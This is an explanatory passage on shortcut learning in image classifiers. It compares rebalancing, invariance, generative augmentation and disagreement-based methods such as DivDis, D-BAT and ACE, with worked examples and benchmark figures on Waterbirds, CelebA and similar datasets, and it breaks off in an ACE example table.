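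*Just Train Twice* (JTT) takes a mistake as the sign. It trains a network by ERM for a short time, collects the training images that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network from the start with extra weight on those images. The idea depends on the first network having learned the shortcut and little else. Garg and colleagues work out how good the sign is under a simple assumption, namely that the first network's answer matches the background in all but a fraction ε of images. If the background matches the class in a share ρ of the sample, then

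minority share among the mistakes = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the values used to represent Waterbirds, the network would misclassify about 235 of the 240 minority images and about 91 of the 4,555 majority images. Minority images would therefore make up 72% of its errors.

Mistakes quickly become a worse sign that an image belongs to a minority group as the network relies less on the shortcut. At ε = 0.05 only half of the misclassified images are minority images, and at ε = 0.20 only 17% are. Joshi and colleagues saw this on the version of SpuCoSun with the slowly learned spurious feature. Each class in that version has three kinds of object, such as golf balls, tennis balls and basketballs, instead of one, and networks partly use the core feature from early on. The researchers counted the errors directly and found that methods of this kind assigned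 more minority images to majority groups than in the other version.

Wrong labels also do harm. If annotators had mislabelled 2% of the majority images in Waterbirds, nearly all of those images would count as mistakes, the minority share of the mistakes would fall from 72% to about 57%, and the second network's training would put extra weight on the mislabelled images. Training the first network for too long is also a problem, because once it has memorised the sample it makes no mistakes to collect.

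*Learning from Failure* replaces the yes-or-no sign with a continuous one. It trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that favours images it already classifies confidently, which pushes it to rely on the easiest cue. A high loss in this biased network is the sign of a minority image, so the second network gives each image the weight ℓ₁/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂), where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the losses of the first and second networks on that image. A landbird on water with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 gets a weight of 0.75, while an ordinary landbird on land with losses of 0.05 and 0.20 gets 0.20.

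This method gives too much weight to images with a high loss in both networks. A mislabelled landbird with a loss of 4.0 in each would get a weight of 0.5, two and a half times that of the ordinary one. The method's results therefore vary between datasets. In SubpopBench, without group labels, it scored 75.0% on Waterbirds, 5.9 points above ERM. On CheXpert it scored 13.7%, compared with 41.7% for ERM, and its average over the 12 datasets was 7.0 points below ERM's.

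A third approach groups images by their encoder features instead of by mistakes or losses. GEORGE, a method from 2020, divides each class into clusters of similar feature vectors and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, according to figures that Garg and colleagues took from earlier papers for their comparison. Clustering doesn't help when the encoder's features divide a class by something other than the shortcut. If the clusters separate ducks from gulls, for example, balancing them doesn't reduce the classifier's reliance on the background.

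NSF uses a simpler geometric sign. It computes the average feature vector of each class and treats an image as a minority example if it lies closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. Li and colleagues prove when this works in a small model. Each bird has a core coordinate of +1 or −1 that gives its class, and a background coordinate of size B whose sign agrees with the class in a share ρ of images. The average waterbird then sits at (2ρ − 1)B on the background coordinate and the average landbird at the opposite value. A waterbird on land is closer to the average landbird exactly when

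(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

For ρ = 0.95, B must exceed 1.05, so the background coordinate has to be only slightly larger than the core one. For ρ = 0.60, the threshold rises to 2.24, more than twice the core coordinate. Below the threshold, no image crosses over and the method finds no minority, even though the shortcut may still do some harm to the classifier. Li and colleagues accept that NSF may not suit weaker biases.

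### Group labels in the validation data

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings. JTT's users must choose when to stop training the first network and how much extra weight to give the images it misclassifies. JTT is usually reported to score 86.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds, but that score depends on choosing these settings with group-labelled validation images. In SubpopBench, where the validation data had no group labels either, JTT scored 71.2%, only 2.1 points above ERM.

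The 15.5-point difference is not a clean measure of what the labels are worth, because the two figures come from different studies. Joshi and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, since they tuned every method on the same group-labelled validation data. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Group labels used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
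| ERM | none | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| JTT | none | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | none | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| DFR | validation images | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing | training images | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | training images | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

UrbanCars has two classes and eight groups. SpuCoAnimals has four classes of birds and dogs, also in eight groups.

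JTT beat ERM by only 3.0 points on Waterbirds, less than the standard deviation of JTT's score across training runs (3.5 points). ERM did much better than it usually does. On CelebA, it scored 78.7% on the worst group and 83.4% on average, while another recent comparison gives it 47.2% and 95.6%. With group labels in the validation data, a developer can pick the rare ERM model that gives up average accuracy to do better on blond men. Much of a training method's apparent merit can therefore come from how its settings were chosen.

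The table also shows that results on Waterbirds overstate how well guessed groups work on harder data. SPARE, which clusters a network's outputs early in training, scored highest of these methods on Waterbirds but 8.3 points below group balancing on SpuCoAnimals. Averaged over all the methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on the datasets with four groups, about 10 on those with eight, and 18 on SpuCoSun, which has sixteen. Joshi and colleagues admit that this comparison can't be controlled, because datasets with more groups also differ in other ways. Part of the increase is also statistical bias, since the minimum of a set of noisy scores tends to be lower when there are more of them.

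A balanced validation set can carry information about groups even after the group labels are removed. In SubpopBench, DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds with only class labels, almost as much as the 90.6% it reached with group labels in the study by Joshi and colleagues. On CelebA, the corresponding scores were 73.7% and 89.1%. A likely explanation is that the Waterbirds validation images already show each class equally often on both backgrounds, so a layer fitted to them can stop relying on the background without group labels. CelebA's validation images are not balanced in this way. If this explanation is right, DFR did well on Waterbirds without group labels mainly because the people who built the dataset had already used group information to balance it.

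Developers without group labels still need a way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training on six datasets, which did not include Waterbirds. They measured how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an *oracle*, which picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy lost 15.0 points on average and 30.9 on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class the model classifies least accurately, lost 1.8 points on average and 0.4 on CheXpert. Developers have little reason not to use this second rule, since it needs only the ordinary class labels.

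Selecting a classifier by worst-class accuracy can still fail when the validation data have the same skew as the training data. Suppose one classifier recognises 98% of waterbirds on water and 40% on land, another recognises 90% and 80%, and waterbirds are the worse class for both. If half the waterbirds in the validation data are on land, the worst-class accuracies are 69% and 85%, and the rule selects the second classifier. If only 5% are on land, the accuracies are 95.1% and 89.5%, and the rule selects the first. Worst-class accuracy guards well against neglect of a rare class, which was a problem in several of the six datasets, but it guards against a shortcut only as far as the validation data contain exceptions to that shortcut.

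### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods that use no group labels reportedly match or exceed DFR's worst-group accuracy. The most successful so far is CHORD, which the research group behind NSF describes in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In any single set of features, pose or species may hide the effect of the background. For photographs, the researchers therefore pass the images through up to six further encoders, each pretrained in a different way, and split every class with NSF's distance rule in each encoder's features. They then return to the original network, look for a rescaling of its features that would remove the difference between the two parts of a class, and keep only the outliers that this rescaling moves back to their own class. Finally, they train a new last layer, drawing equally from these outliers and ordinary images.

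The figures below come from their comparison. For each competing method, they used the better of the published result and their own reproduction. This favours the competing methods, but it also means that the methods did not all have the same tuning.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| NSF | none | 91.1% | 84.3% |
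| CHORD | none | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| DFR | validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

CHORD's lead over DFR is too small to distinguish from sampling error. With 642 test images in a group, the 95% interval at 93% accuracy is about two points either way. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's test set as in its training set, there are only about 170 of them, and the interval is almost five points either way. The table does support the claim that a method without group labels can now equal methods that use them on these two datasets. The extra encoders contribute to this result. When Li and colleagues replaced their six splits of CelebA with random ones of the same size, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%.

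The "none" for CHORD needs the same caution as earlier claims of this kind, such as the NSF paper's listing of JTT as using no validation group labels, which the CHORD paper corrects. CHORD finds its outliers and trains its new layer on validation images, and in Waterbirds those images have balanced backgrounds. In NSF's small model, a balanced sample has ρ = 0.5, so (2ρ − 1)B² is zero and no image should ever cross over. Real features are more complicated than the model's two coordinates, and the method evidently finds useful images anyway, but the proof does not explain why. CelebA is the stricter test, and the gain there is large.

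Simple baselines remain hard to beat on some data. On CheXpert, CHORD reached 71.4% and NSF 70.2%, with SubpopBench's preprocessing and groups. In SubpopBench, with no group labels, resampling the two classes had already reached 74.3% and DFR 75.8%. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their own networks, and CHORD's ERM baseline was about ten points lower than SubpopBench's. Still, a developer with a class imbalance of that size should try balancing the classes first.

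Garg and colleagues built a *neural classification tree*, which sends each training image to an "easy" or a "hard" branch, depending on whether the network classified it correctly. The finished classifier keeps both branches so that every prediction shows which branch it came from. It scored 88.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds, between the published 86.7% for JTT and the 92.1% they list for DFR. The hard branches received 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. The branches are less pure than these rates suggest, because the easy branch missed 7.7% of landbirds on land. At the training proportions, that would be about 270 images, compared with about 150 landbirds on water in the hard branch.

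All of these benchmarks supply a fair number of minority images for choosing settings. In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender instead used small training and validation sets with the same very strong correlation, as might happen with images from a single hospital. They conclude that having too few minority images in the validation data makes the choice of models and settings unreliable.

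If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training sample, it would contain only 14 waterbirds on land. If a developer tried 16 combinations of settings, each with a true accuracy of 75% on that group and with independent errors, the best would appear to score 93% on average, by luck. The shortage would also hurt DFR's training, because a balanced set can be no larger than four times the smallest group, and 56 images are very few for fitting a layer with thousands of weights.

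Delzer and Bender also tested each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from a tool that clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction. The tool worked less well when the features were complex or the minority was very small, which is when a developer would need it most. Their results for group DRO deserve some caution because they applied it to an already biased network, to make the comparison with other corrections fair, instead of using it from the start of training.

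Methods that use explanations of a network's predictions generally did better than DFR and group DRO in the experiments. The most consistent was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which adds altered copies of training images to the sample. This creates new minority examples, whereas reweighting can only repeat existing ones.

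## Training on several environments and on altered images

Rebalancing depends on someone labelling or guessing the groups. Many collections already record where each image came from, which can also help. An *environment* is a source of training data with its own correlations, such as one hospital or one country. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. Green predicts "cow" in both countries but more strongly in one, whereas the animal's shape predicts it equally well in both. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which erases this difference.

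A feature whose link to the class is the same in every environment is therefore more likely to be core, but this inference can fail in both directions. If 90% of the cows stood on grass in both countries, green would look as stable as shape. A core feature can also look unstable when the class is more common in one environment than in another. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine. A patient with the shadow then has a 90% chance of pneumonia at a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia, but only 50% at one where a tenth do.

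### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) turns the idea into a training objective. It looks for an encoder Φ and a final classifier w that solve

min Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v∘Φ) for every environment e

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The constraint means that nobody could improve the final classifier by refitting it to a single environment. If Φ passes on the green background, the best w differs between the two countries, so no single w satisfies the constraint.

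Because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, this problem is hard to solve directly. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let Φ output the final score, multiply that score by a number s, and measure how fast the loss in each environment changes as s moves away from 1:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(s·Φ)/ds at s = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when the scores are neither too confident nor too cautious in that environment. The setting λ sets the weight of the penalty.

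Coloured MNIST, on which Pezeshki and colleagues also tested their penalty, comes from this paper. Digits from 0 to 4 have one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, apart from the quarter of labels that are deliberately wrong. The two training sets are the environments, and they differ only in how often the colour agrees with the label. The best weight for each cue on its own is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

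| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Best weight on colour | 1.39 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Digit agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Best weight on digit | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A rule that uses only colour, fitted to the pooled data, gives colour a weight of 1.73. This makes its predictions too confident in the first environment and too cautious in the second. The derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A rule that uses only the digit has a penalty of zero but a higher loss, 1.125 against 0.845 summed over the two environments. The digit rule therefore has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds about 19.

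| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a network trained on images without the colours, even though no one had specified colour as the shortcut.

The penalty is looser than the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines it on a two-bit version of the task, with one bit for the digit and one for the colour. In one case, the digit indicates the wrong label 10% of the time, and the colour does so 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. With labels of ±1 and a squared loss, the penalty is zero for a rule that always gives the digit's class a score of 0.80. It is also zero for a rule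 that gives that class 0.96 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.29 when it doesn't. The rule that uses colour has the lower average loss (0.32 against 0.36), so even an infinite λ would not rule it out. Both rules still choose the digit's class, so the only harm here is misplaced confidence.

### The number of environments

Coloured MNIST has two training environments and one shortcut, but photographs have many more possible shortcuts. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed why the number of shortcuts matters. In its model, the core features have the same distribution for each class in every environment, while the averages of d spurious features change between environments. The paper assumes unlimited data, so its results are not due to small samples.

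For linear data and rules, IRM provably finds the best rule based on core features if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, some rule that also uses spurious features meets the constraint and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it instead.

An invented example with two spurious features shows how. Suppose that waterbirds average 1 on a background cue and 2 on a brightness cue in one park, and 2 and 1 in another, while landbirds average the negatives of these values. The sum of the cues averages 3 for waterbirds in both parks. If the cues vary equally around their averages, the sum predicts the class equally well in both parks, and IRM will use it. In a new park where waterbirds average −1 and −2, the sum points to the wrong class. A third training park where waterbirds average 2 on both cues would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the cues has the same non-zero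 average in all three training parks.

The linear guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues also required many environments, and they called it pessimistic because two had been enough in their experiments. They had no guarantee for non-linear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a negative result for that case by constructing a classifier that uses only core features on nearly all the training data but, on inputs far from the training environments, uses everything ERM would. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows, so the penalty hardly separates it from the right rule. In a new environment far enough away, the classifier behaves like ERM on nearly every input, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, it is almost always wrong.

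This proves that a bad solution with a nearly perfect score exists, not that gradient descent will find it. The result still removes the main reason to trust IRM, which was meant for those distant environments. Consistent with this, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that such methods suit simple cues that shift strongly, as in Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds, but not subtle shifts spread over many features. Even on Coloured MNIST, the advantage over ERM can be small. In that paper's version, IRM scored 72.0% on shifted data and ERM 69.0% when each had 500 training images. With 2,000 images, they scored 91.0% and 90.0%.

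### DomainBed

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, the test suite with which they found that ERM matched the specialised methods. They held out one environment at a time for testing and trained nine methods on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point.

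The study also changed how researchers read the IRM result, because it compared three ways of choosing settings such as λ:

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
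| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Coloured MNIST figures average over three tests, each with a different environment hidden. When the environment with reversed colours is hidden, ERM predicts from colour and gets about 10%. When either of the others is hidden, the reversed environment is in the training data and nearly cancels the colour's link to the label, so ERM predicts from the digit and gets about 75%. The three results average 53%, so ERM's 52.0% is about what one would expect.

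IRM has a clear lead only when the developer can choose λ on images from the test environment. On images like the training data, a classifier that follows colour scores 85% and one that follows the digit scores 75%, so choosing λ by accuracy on those images favours a value too small to work. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM on average, even with settings chosen on the test environment.

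DomainBed is good evidence that these methods do not generally improve on ERM, but weaker evidence about shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not how they should be labelled. A classifier trained on photographs and tested on sketches may lack suitable features, and an invariance penalty cannot supply them.

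Newer evaluations largely agree. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies in which ERM on pooled data was hard to beat, including one where further tuning lifted ERM above all recent methods on DomainBed. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM and CORAL, a method that matches the means and covariances of features across environments. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, ERM scored 67.1% and CORAL 67.3%. On the wildlife images of Terra Incognita, ERM scored 49.0% and CORAL 41.6%. An earlier benchmark had put CORAL 1.5 points ahead on those images, so that ranking is a poor basis for choosing a method.

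The average over many datasets can still hide differences between kinds of shift. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) built many small datasets with known amounts of spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance, and recorded how well ERM and four rebalancing methods did on each. It then trained a selector to predict, from such properties alone, which methods would come within five points of the best. On datasets not used to train it, the selector's choices gave lower worst-group error than always using any one method. The selector normally needs labels for the attribute that might be spurious, so it does not help a developer who has no idea what the shortcut is.

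### Background swaps and targeted augmentation

A developer who does suspect a particular shortcut can change the training images. Ordinary data augmentation crops, flips or slightly recolours images at random and keeps their labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, since a property that varies at random no longer predicts the class. *Targeted augmentation* randomises only the property suspected of being spurious. On Coloured MNIST, recolouring every digit at random would make colour useless and leave the digit intact. DomainBed forbids this on its artificial datasets because it would reveal the solution. Random recolouring could do harm on other datasets, because it would also hide core features such as the colour of a bird's plumage.

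In Waterbirds, the background is the obvious feature to alter. Pasting the 1,057 waterbirds on water onto land backgrounds creates up to 1,057 new minority examples. These include birds in awkward poses that may be missing from the original 56 waterbirds on land, so the swap can also reduce a geometric skew.

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) automate the background swap. One pretrained model locates the bird and another traces its outline. An image generator then makes four new versions of each training image by repainting everything else from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". They train the encoder to give two versions of the same bird vectors that are similar to each other and unlike those of other birds. Finally, they fine-tune the network with group DRO, using group labels.

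This method reached 92.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.6% for group DRO on the original images, a difference well within sampling error. Without the matching step, the repainted images gave only 89.6%, so new backgrounds alone did not improve on rebalancing. The gain was much larger on MetaShift, at 81.7% against 67.1%. In the usual version of that dataset, the training cats are on beds and sofas, the training dogs are with benches and bikes, and the test animals are all with shelves, so the training sample lacks backgrounds that an image generator can supply.

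### SAGE

Background swaps require a developer to know that the background is the problem. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, try to generate the missing images without that knowledge. Their method has five steps:

1. Pass the training images through CLIP and divide each class into clusters of similar vectors. The clustering algorithm sets the number of clusters itself.
2. Invent a new word for each cluster, and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on the training images with captions of the form "a photo of [class], [new word]". The generator learns what each word means from the images in its cluster.
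3. Merge words of the same class whose learned meanings are nearly the same, so that one kind of picture doesn't count several times.
4. Generate as many images as the original sample contains, choosing each merged cluster with a probability inversely proportional to its size. A cluster of 25 images is chosen ten times as often as one of 250. Train a network by ERM on the real and generated images together.
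5. Generate a smaller set with the same number of images from every merged cluster, and refit the network's last layer on it, as DFR does with real images.

Two of the Waterbirds clusters with unusual backgrounds had only 25 images each, and the generator produced birds on similar backgrounds when prompted with those clusters' words. SAGE's worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, compared with 73.2%, 44.6% and 64.2% for ERM. Among the earlier methods compared that used no group labels, the best scores were 88.7%, 78.0% and 73.5%. CHORD scores higher than SAGE on Waterbirds and CelebA, but unlike SAGE it trains on the benchmark's validation images.

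Most of SAGE's gain comes from the last step. Luo and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the real images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| ERM with added images from an untuned generator | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| ERM with added SAGE images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| ERM on the real images, last layer refitted on generated images (best size) | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

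As with DFR, ERM had already learned useful features, and generated images were good enough to correct how the last layer weighted those features. However, the result depended on the number of images. On Waterbirds, 8, 12 and 16 generated images per word gave 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9%. A developer without group labels could not have known that 12 was best.

The clusters also identify the shortcut less reliably than they first appear to. Luo and colleagues report that 93.7% of Waterbirds images have the most common background in their cluster, but treating each class as a single cluster would already give 86.0%. On CelebA the corresponding figures are 98.2% and 58.0%, so the clusters there separate men from women very well. Some rare clusters will reflect pose or lighting, and generating more images like those does not address the background shortcut.

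### Artefacts and inherited biases

Generated images can introduce a new shortcut. Suppose a developer adds generated images only to the minority groups of Waterbirds, 1,001 of waterbirds on land and 3,314 of landbirds on water, and the generator leaves a faint trace in every image. A network could then predict the type of bird that matches the background when the trace is absent, and the other type when it is present. This rule is right on all 4,315 generated images and 95% of the real ones, or 97.4% of the enlarged sample, but it misclassifies every real waterbird on land.

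One remedy, which Luo and colleagues attribute to an earlier method called FFR, is to train first on balanced generated images and then only on real ones. Another, used by Yadav and colleagues, is to alter images from every group so that the trace is less predictive of the class. The last step of SAGE is also partly protected, because all the images used to refit the layer are generated.

The generator also has biases from its own training data. If most of its pictures of waterbirds showed water, a request for "a photo of a waterbird" will usually produce more of the majority group. That could explain why images from the untuned generator lowered the Waterbirds score, although a fall of 2.7 points in a single run may be chance. Fine-tuning on the skewed sample risks adding little variety, because a generator that learns a word from 25 photographs may reproduce those same birds. Yadav and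 colleagues name the quality and diversity of the generated images as their method's main limitation, and plan to filter out poor images.

Errors in generated images also make published comparisons harder to interpret, because results depend on the generator, the prompts and the filtering. DDB is a method that generates minority images and then prunes them. Luo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 93.0%, while Yadav and colleagues list it as 88.4%. That gap is larger than the differences between most methods in either comparison.

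## Samples in which two concepts never come apart

Rebalancing requires images that break a correlation, and a background swap requires a developer who knows which property to change. Both may be missing. If every husky in a collection appears on snow and every lion in the desert, a rule based on the animal and one based on the background fit the labels equally well.

If every husky in the training sample is on snow and every lion is on sand, reweighting the images cannot separate a rule based on the animal from one based on the ground. Two rules that give an image the same score have the same loss on it, whatever its weight. Group DRO cannot compute a loss for huskies on sand or lions on snow, because the sample has no such images. JTT upweights the training images that a first classifier gets wrong, but a classifier that uses the ground gets none wrong. Held-out images from the same source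 don't help, because the two rules agree on those too. Adding environments also fails if each animal always appears on the same ground in all of them.

When two concepts always occur together in the training sample, the outcome depends on which rule the network learns most easily. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports that ERM, group DRO and JTT all did no better than guessing on MNIST-CIFAR when the test labels depended only on the vehicle.

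Such a task is *underspecified*, meaning that several plausible rules fit the data equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which cites *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) for this idea, also gives a medical example in which two concepts are almost completely correlated. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain to treat it. A classifier that learns to detect the drain will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

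### Asking a person which concept was meant

The proposal to ask someone in such cases predates the training methods that now use it. Arbital, a wiki with articles on AI alignment, calls the problem an "inductive ambiguity". Its example is a fable about a network meant to find camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks came from sunny days and all those without from cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

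An ordinary request for more labels might not expose the mistake. A program that classifies by brightness is least certain about pictures of medium brightness, so it would ask the user to label those. The user, unaware of the problem, would answer "not tanks", and the program would then classify only very bright pictures as tanks. To do better, it has to detect that a second simple concept fits the same labels, and then ask about a picture on which the two concepts give different answers, such as a tank under clouds.

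Leask, Armstrong and Gorman call the tank story apocryphal, but they recreated it by fine-tuning a CLIP model on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests. The classifier perfectly separated the 30 training images they show. When it ranked 30 images in which brightness was less closely linked to tanks, the "tank" end of the ranking contained more pictures without a tank than with one. Their program then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels. A person could tell which classifier was right by looking at the two images on which they gave the most different results. This is an illustration rather than a test, because they give no accuracy figures and do not describe the algorithm.

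Armstrong uses the term *concept extrapolation* for the general task of extending a concept to situations where the features behind it no longer occur together. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he points out that a concept can have one natural extension or several. "Car" has one natural extension to cars in a new colour, which are still cars. "Temperature", however, split into a physical quantity and a feeling of hot or cold, and the older use of the word doesn't determine which is the real one.

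### Agreement on old images, disagreement on new ones

Three methods turn this idea into a training procedure: DivDis, which comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, D-BAT and ACE. All three need a set of new images in which the concepts sometimes conflict, but these images need no labels. The procedure is to

1. train two or more classifiers to give the right answers on the labelled sample, usually as *heads*, which are separate final layers on one shared encoder,
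2. add a loss term that makes the heads disagree on new images,
3. ask a person to label a few new images on which the heads disagree, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

New images show which properties vary separately, even without labels. In Armstrong's example, each training picture shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, although each curve of each digit would also separate the classes. If the new images show zeros above ones, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits. If they join left and right halves of different digits, the useful distinction is between the left and right halves.

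Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to learn the same shortcut, so training several of them does not have the same effect. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis) tested this on Waterbirds after removing both minority groups from the training sample. Choosing between two ordinary networks gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, while choosing between two DivDis heads gave 82.4%.

In the last step, a single label can be enough to choose between two heads in a two-class task if both are accurate, because exactly one of them is right about any image on which they disagree. One label was enough on MNIST-CIFAR. With complete correlation, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. The number of labels needed depends on which images the person labels. If the heads disagree on a tenth of the new images, labelling them at random takes ten labels, on average, to reach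 the first useful one.

### Three losses and the mix rate

The *mix rate* is the share of new images whose labels differ under the two concepts. In the Waterbirds test set it is 0.5, because half the birds are on the unusual background. Each of the three losses combines the ordinary loss on labelled images with a term for the new images, and each term suits different mix rates.

DivDis minimises

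Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

where L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labelled images and I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the new images. The optional last term keeps the proportions of each head's answers close to an expected distribution p(y). Without it, a head could reduce the mutual information to zero by giving every new image the same class. Simply maximising disagreement would not work either, because a head that always reversed the other's answer would rely on the same feature.

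Mutual information is zero only when the answers are statistically independent. If each concept splits the images evenly, independent answers differ half the time, so the loss suits a mix rate of 0.5. The new images in the Waterbirds experiment above met this condition because their backgrounds were balanced. At a mix rate of 0.1, the correct pair of heads would have a mutual information of 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and a pair that wrongly disagreed on half of the images would have a lower loss.

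D-BAT comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains one model in the ordinary way and then trains a second, separate model to minimise

L(h₂) + α · average of −ln[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)] over the new images

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average is zero only if they are certain to disagree on every new image, which is correct only at a mix rate of 1. For an ordinary duck on a lake, two models that both put "waterbird" at 99% get a penalty of 3.9. If the second model drops to 1%, the penalty falls to 0.02, although its answer is now wrong. The weight α limits this harm, and the researchers used values from 1 down to one millionth.

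Pagliardini and colleagues prove that when two features are equally predictive and the first model learns one, the second will learn the other, but the proof assumes that the features conflict in every new image. On pictures that joined a digit to a car or a truck, ERM scored 50.0%, no better than chance. D-BAT scored 73.3% when the new images came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles. The researchers train the models one after the other because joint training was unstable and could fail to learn the simplest rule, which may be the right one.

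ACE, the newest of the three, comes from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It assumes only a lower bound on the mix rate. Two heads can disagree in two patterns, (0, 1) and (1, 0). For each pattern, ACE finds the k new images most likely to show it, where k is half the bound times the number of new images in the batch. It then adds the loss

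(1/k) Σ_{top k for (0,1)} [−ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ_{top k for (1,0)} [−ln p₁(1) − ln p₂(0)]

This makes the heads disagree more confidently on the new images where they already disagree most, and leaves the others alone. A correct pair of heads can bring the loss to zero at any mix rate, as long as each pattern is at least as common as assumed in the bound.

### One step of ACE

Suppose two heads have been trained on Waterbirds without its minority groups. Both rely mostly on the background, but head B relies on it slightly less because of the heads' random starting weights. A batch contains eight new images and the bound is 0.25, so k is 1. The table gives each head's probability of "waterbird" and the probability of each pattern of disagreement. The program has no access to the descriptions in the first column.

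| New image | Head A | Head B | A "waterbird", B "landbird" | A "landbird", B "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on land | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Landbird on land | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on land | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
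| Landbird on water | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.32** | 0.12 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | **0.30** |

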